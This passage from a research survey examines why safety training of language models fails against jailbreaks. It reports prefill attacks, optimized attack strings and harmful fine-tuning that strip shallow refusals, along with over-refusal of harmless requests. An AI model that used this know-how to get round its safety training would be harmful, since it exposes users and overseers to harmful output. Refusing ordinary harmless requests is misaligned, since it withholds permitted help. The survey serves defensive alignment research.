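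The same could be happening in adversarial training. R2D2's loss includes a term that directly lowers the probability of a harmful answer, and Hu and colleagues' method and LAT use similar terms. A model could reduce this term by becoming worse at writing such answers, without changing how it represents the prompt. Broad protection would then be evidence that harmful answers have something in common, but little evidence about whether recognition or refusal had generalized to new prompts.

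Detecting harm in the answer can provide a lot of protection. Zou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's activations as it wrote, and stopped any answer the classifier flagged. On Mistral, this reduced average attack success from 80.6 to 19.0 percent, while circuit breakers reduced it to 11.2 percent. The attackers didn't know about the classifier, so it might do much worse against someone who adapted to it.

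Researchers could distinguish the explanations by measuring the harm and refusal representations at the end of the prompt, before and after adversarial training. If training improved the model's recognition of harm, the harm representation should strengthen on unfamiliar attacks. If it improved the connection between recognition and refusal, the refusal representation should strengthen while the harm representation stays about the same. If neither changes and the model begins to comply before breaking off, the training has probably blocked the answer.

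## Regularization and the depth of refusal

Regularization influences which of the many solutions that fit the training examples a model learns, either by adding a penalty or by restricting how the weights can move. Unlike adversarial training, it leaves the examples unchanged. If jailbreaks succeed because safety training generalizes poorly, a good regularizer should make them less successful without any new data.

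### What the usual penalty favors

A useful regularizer would make shortcuts, such as refusing any request that contains alarming words, more costly than refusing requests because they are harmful.

The usual drift penalty doesn't do this, because it is the same for any two rules that give the same answers to the training prompts. The penalty also discourages refusal wherever the starting model would comply, so Su and colleagues instead penalized drift from the starting model's answer to a safer prompt.

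The penalty has little influence on what happens partway through a harmful answer, either. For a reply y to a prompt x, the expected drift is a sum over token positions t:

drift = Σₜ E[KL(π(·|x, y_<t) ‖ π₀(·|x, y_<t))],

where y_<t is the part of the reply before position t. The average (E) covers replies that the trained model itself writes. A model that has learned to begin with a refusal almost never writes a harmful opening, so training offers few chances to reward or penalize what follows one. In principle, the best solution would still turn back to a refusal at that point, provided the reward favors such recoveries. In practice, the model rarely produces one to learn from.

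### Refusals that are a few tokens deep

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) found this weakness in the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. They paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. At each position in an answer, they compared the next-token predictions of each safety-trained model with those of the pretrained model it came from. The KL divergence between the two sets of predictions was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained models continued it much as the pretrained models would.

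Changing only the first words of a model's response can make the model look safe. Qi and colleagues gave the pretrained models the same requests but started each response with the first words of a refusal. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers.

| Opening supplied | Llama 2 7B, pretrained | Gemma 7B, pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
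| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Pretraining had already taught these models how to continue a refusal, so safety training could succeed by teaching them only how to start one. People don't write example answers that begin to help and then refuse, so training on the usual data doesn't penalize a model for learning only the start.

The learning process may also favor shallow refusal. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that early tokens receive a stronger training signal because all later predictions depend on them. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives a similar concentration of the training signal on early tokens for any safety objective, as long as the model tends to stay consistent with what it has already written.

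Some training methods affect more than the first few tokens of an answer. Kumar and colleagues measured how strongly training suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers. Between positions 20 and 100, the average suppression was 2.7 times as large after their staged curriculum as after ordinary preference training on the same data. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports that training on safety reasoning kept the KL divergence from the starting model high throughout the answer on safety data, but low on general data. Kumar and colleagues' measurement is better evidence, because KL divergence measures how much a model has changed, not whether it has become safer.

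The model may still detect harm at these later positions. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the markers that normally introduce the assistant's turn into the middle of harmful answers. The activations at those markers separated harmful from harmless text more clearly the further into the answer they were inserted. This fits the subtler version of the hypothesis, in which recognition of harm generalizes but refusal doesn't.

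### Teaching a model to turn back

To deepen refusal, Qi and colleagues wrote training examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then abruptly becomes a refusal. Each of 256 examples had a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat to minimize

α × E[−log π(r | x, h_≤k)] + (1 − α) × E[−log π(y′ | x′)],

where h_≤k is the first k tokens of the harmful answer. Half the time k was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. The other term preserved the model's answers y′ to harmless requests x′, and α was 0.2.

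| Attack | Original model | With recovery examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimized strings (HEx-PHI requests) | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimized strings (AdvBench requests) | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Many sampling settings, worst answer counted (HEx-PHI) | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Code-completion format | 82.5% | 53.5% |

The figures for prefills, strings and sampling settings are averages over three runs. The model's general helpfulness score fell slightly, from 51.8 to 49.5, but that test doesn't measure over-refusal. Qi and colleagues compared the new model with the original, which had not been trained on the additional refusals. Training a model on the same 256 requests with ordinary refusals would show how much of the improvement against optimized strings and code came from the recovery examples.

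Their tests of training depth are more informative about generalization. They varied the maximum length of the harmful openings in the training data, then tested the models on prefills of different lengths.

| Longest opening in training | 5-token prefill | 20-token prefill | 40-token prefill | 160-token prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 42.1% | 56.1% | 57.0% | 47.9% |
| 5 tokens | 3.0% | 30.6% | 41.8% | 40.0% |
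| 25 tokens | 0.9% | 6.4% | 15.2% | 22.7% |
| 100 tokens | 2.8% | 3.4% | 4.5% | 6.7% |

Here we can measure unfamiliarity separately from whether the model fails, by how far the prefill extends past the openings used in training. When the model was trained on openings of up to 5 tokens, attack success rose from 3.0 to 41.8 percent as the prefill grew to 40 tokens. The original model was no easier to attack with 160 tokens than with 20, which suggests that the rise did not come from longer prefills pushing harder toward compliance. This is some of the clearest support for the hypothesis from experiments on refusal, though it concerns unfamiliar positions in an answer rather than unfamiliar prompts.

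Gains from training models to refuse after partly unsafe answers are not evidence for regularization, because the examples add both data and a new target behavior. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) uses this kind of training and reports better resistance to several kinds of jailbreak, including unfamiliar ones.

### Protecting refusal from later fine-tuning

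Qi and colleagues proposed a regularizer for a different problem, which is that fine-tuning can easily remove a model's refusals when they are shallow. After six training steps on 100 harmful examples, Llama 2 7B Chat's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5 to 87.9 percent. The model's predictions for the first few tokens changed the most.

Their constraint limits these changes. With σ as the logistic function, fine-tuning minimizes

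−Σₜ (2/βₜ) log σ(βₜ log[π(yₜ|x, y_<t)/π_safe(yₜ|x, y_<t)]),

where π_safe is the safety-trained model before fine-tuning. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this multiplies each token's gradient by

2/(1 + ρ^βₜ),

where ρ is how many times more likely the token has become. If a token is ten times as likely as before, its gradient shrinks to 2 percent of the ordinary size when βₜ is 2, but only to 89 percent when βₜ is 0.1. Qi and colleagues set βₜ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

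They also raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps, because the constraint has no effect until fine-tuning has begun to change the model. The table gives the rate of harmful answers after fine-tuning, with and without this warm-up.

| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary | Ordinary, with warm-up | Constrained | Constrained, with warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
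| Examples of total obedience | 79.5% | 44.8% | 69.6% | 8.1% |
| Harmless summaries | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |

Protecting against harmful data required both the constraint and the warm-up. On the harmless summaries, the warm-up alone produced nearly all the improvement. Concentrating the constraint on early tokens let models learn more of what fine-tuning was meant to teach. When βₜ was 2 for every token, harmful examples had almost no effect, but a model fine-tuned on mathematics scored only 2.1 percent, compared with 37.4 percent under the early-token constraint.

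*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) applies a KL penalty only to tokens important for safety. Safety was highest at a penalty strength of 3, and strengths above 5 interfered with learning the new task.

Resisting fine-tuning is different from resisting jailbreaks. The constraint keeps a model close to its safety-trained version, so it also preserves that version's failures on unfamiliar prompts and prefills. Training on the recovery examples greatly reduced the success of prefills, but fine-tuning the resulting model on harmful examples still raised its rate of harmful answers to 55.2 percent.

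### A weaker penalty, or less training

In *Safety Instincts*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of the KL penalty during safety training itself. They rewarded models for confident answers, because chat models tend to be more confident when refusing a harmful request than when complying. They trained the models on 15,000 unlabeled prompts and tested them against 20 jailbreak methods.

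For Llama 3.1 8B, average attack success was 15.7 percent before this training. It fell to 6.4 percent with the penalty strength β at 0.01, 0.9 percent at 0.001 and 0.3 percent at 0.0001. A weaker penalty gave more protection, as we would expect if the penalty preserves a readiness to comply. But the weakest penalty also cut a reasoning score by 5.6 points, and Shen and colleagues suspect overfitting to refusal patterns. They don't report variation between seeds or over-refusal at each penalty strength, so the improvement may partly reflect a general reluctance to answer.

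The odds formula predicts a larger effect than this. If the reward gap stayed the same, the result at 0.01 implies that attacks should have succeeded less than once in 100,000 tries at 0.001, but they succeeded about nine times in 1,000. Training may have stopped well short of the optimum, or the preference for refusing may not have carried over to some attacks. Averaging over prompts of unequal difficulty would also weaken the predicted effect.

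Early stopping limits how much training changes a model, without adding a penalty. Shen and colleagues suggest it to avoid over-refusal, since their models occasionally refused harmless questions late in training. But it doesn't fix training that makes a model less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), small models learned from a safer model's responses and became easier to jailbreak. Varying the training from one to five epochs and changing the learning rate did not improve safety overall.

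Weight decay, which shrinks weights toward zero during training, still needs a comparable test. A researcher could safety-train copies of one model on the same data, using several decay strengths and at least five random seeds for each. Every copy would then be tested on types of attack absent from training and on harmless requests disguised in the same ways. Testing checkpoints saved at regular intervals during training would also show the effect of early stopping.

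### Low-rank updates

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's weights and learns a restricted change to them. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, it learns two thin matrices whose product is added to the original. At rank 8, the thin matrices contain about 66,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. Training fewer numbers might make the model less able to memorize the safety data.

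In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained three models on 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe responses, either with LoRA or by adjusting all the weights. The table shows attack success on WildJailbreak, which was not in the training data, and scores on a general knowledge test.

| Model | Attack success: original | All weights | LoRA | Knowledge: original | All weights | LoRA |
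|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.1% | 0.1% | 7.8% | 70.4 | 67.2 | 69.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.3% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 54.5 | 9.3 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 56.7% | 0.0% | 7.2% | 56.8 | 6.3 | 53.4 |

Adjusting all the weights gave the lowest attack success, but it ruined two of the models. Guessing on the four-option knowledge test would score about 25, so Llama's score of 9 suggests it had largely stopped answering. Mou and colleagues read replies and found that the fully trained models often refused harmless requests, but they didn't measure how often. LoRA preserved usefulness much better. We can't tell whether it also made refusal generalize better, because we can't fairly compare attack success between a working model and one that refuses almost everything.

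When Mou and colleagues trained all of a model's weights on a mix of safety data and ordinary conversations, knowledge scores recovered, but WildJailbreak attacks succeeded more often than they did with LoRA. But the LoRA models were trained on safety data alone. Training both kinds of model on the same mix and comparing them at equal rates of over-refusal would separate the effect of the method from that of the data. LoRA also moved the weights farther than full training did in most layers, so it isn't simply a smaller change.

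*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports variation between seeds, though for classifiers that judge prompts rather than models that refuse them. One type of classifier scored 63.8 on WildJailbreak when trained with LoRA and 69.6 when training adjusted all its weights. For another type, the choice of method made little difference (55.7 with LoRA and 57.7 without). Training it to give a reason with each verdict made a larger difference, raising both scores to about 69.

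The share of harmless prompts that these classifiers flagged had a standard deviation of 9 to 20 percentage points across random seeds. At a standard deviation of 15, two runs of the same method would typically differ by about 17 points. If models trained to refuse vary as much, many reported differences in over-refusal could be due to chance.

### Flat minima

Some researchers think a solution generalizes better if small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. Such a solution is called a flat minimum. Sharpness-aware minimization looks for one by solving

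min_θ max_‖ε‖≤ρ L(θ + ε),

where ε is a small change to the weights θ. It resembles adversarial training, except that the simulated attacker changes the model instead of the prompt.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, apply a related idea after ordinary safety training. They compare the safety loss at pairs of randomly shifted weights and move the model toward the side with the lower loss. They prove that, under smoothness assumptions, one such step reduces the average harm that random shifts do. They aim to preserve refusal when noise disturbs the model or someone compresses it by storing the weights less precisely. But a jailbreak changes the input rather than the weights, and a word-based shortcut could survive small changes to the weights.

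Theory does not guarantee that flatness improves generalization. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) proves that, even for simple convex problems, sharpness-aware methods can find solutions that generalize worse than those from ordinary gradient descent. As recently as October 2026, *Flat-RLVR* (2026) described itself as the first use of sharpness-aware minimization in language model post-training, and it studied reasoning. Research on refusal still lacks a comparison of ordinary and sharpness-aware training that uses the same safety data and equal computation, and tests both on held-out jailbreaks.

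### Treating every disguise alike

Another approach is to concentrate on the kind of prompt a model handles worst. Group-robust training minimizes

max_g E_x∼g[L(θ; x)],

where each group g might be one style of jailbreak. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) provides a motive, since attack success after preference training varied much more between attack styles than between topics. The paper also varied the number of styles in training from 1 to 12. Greater variety sometimes helped, but not significantly, which is some evidence against the hypothesis.

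*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) develops an objective of this general kind, but tests it on changes in people's preferences, not on jailbreaks. Even a good test on jailbreaks might show little benefit, because if a model already refuses every training prompt correctly, the loss for the worst group is close to zero and the objective can improve little. Researchers would need to hold out whole attack styles from training to learn whether the objective helps.

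Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Intent, Not Form*, instead penalize inconsistency between disguises. They put 250 harmful and 500 harmless requests into the same seven disguises, so that a disguise alone couldn't reveal whether to refuse. For each prompt, a score s compares the model's preference for words that begin a refusal with its preference for words that begin an answer. One penalty is the variance of s across disguises of the same request. The other is

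max(0, m − s̄) for a harmful request and max(0, m + s̄) for a harmless one,

where s̄ is the average score and m is a margin. The variance term alone can't determine whether the model should consistently refuse or consistently answer, so the other term supplies the direction.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5 7B. All the trained versions used the same requests and disguises.

| Training | Refused reworded harmful requests | Refused harmless requests |
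|---|---|---|
| None added | 22.1% | 25.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 63.6% | 69.7% |
| With variance penalty | 51.2% | 74.5% |
| With direction penalty | 50.6% | 48.7% |
| With both | 46.7% | 17.4% |

The consistency penalty alone made the model worse at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. With both penalties, the model refused fewer harmful requests than after ordinary fine-tuning, but also far fewer harmless ones. Llama 3.1 8B with both penalties refused 42.2 percent of harmful requests, compared with 41.8 percent after ordinary fine-tuning, and 38.9 percent of harmless ones, compared with 67.4 percent. Together, the penalties seem to help models distinguish harmful from harmless requests.

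The Qwen result is sensitive to the margin m, however. Over-refusal was 17.4 percent with m at 5, but 29.3 percent at 2.5 and 49.4 percent at 7.5. Without repeated seeds, we can't tell how much of this variation is chance.

On Qwen, the average success rate of 15 attack families absent from training fell from 48.3 to 16.8 percent. Wu and colleagues compared the regularized model with the original on these attacks, but not with the model that had ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. The second comparison would show whether the penalties improved generalization or whether the disguises in the data caused the drop.

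### Does any regularizer help without new data?

No method for regularizing or deepening refusal has yet been shown to make held-out jailbreaks less successful without increasing over-refusal, in a comparison that uses the same data and target behavior and is repeated across random seeds. Methods that spread refusal more widely inside the model are promising. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) reports better resistance to three jailbreak methods, with slightly less over-refusal in three of four models. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) trains models to rebuild refusal along several independent directions, so that suppressing one direction doesn't disable refusal.

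The strongest evidence is for loosening a regularizer, which Shen and colleagues did by weakening a penalty and Kumar and colleagues did by resetting the reference model. But a looser regularizer increases the weight of the refusal reward on every prompt, so it should help whether refusal generalized poorly or a competing objective outweighed it.
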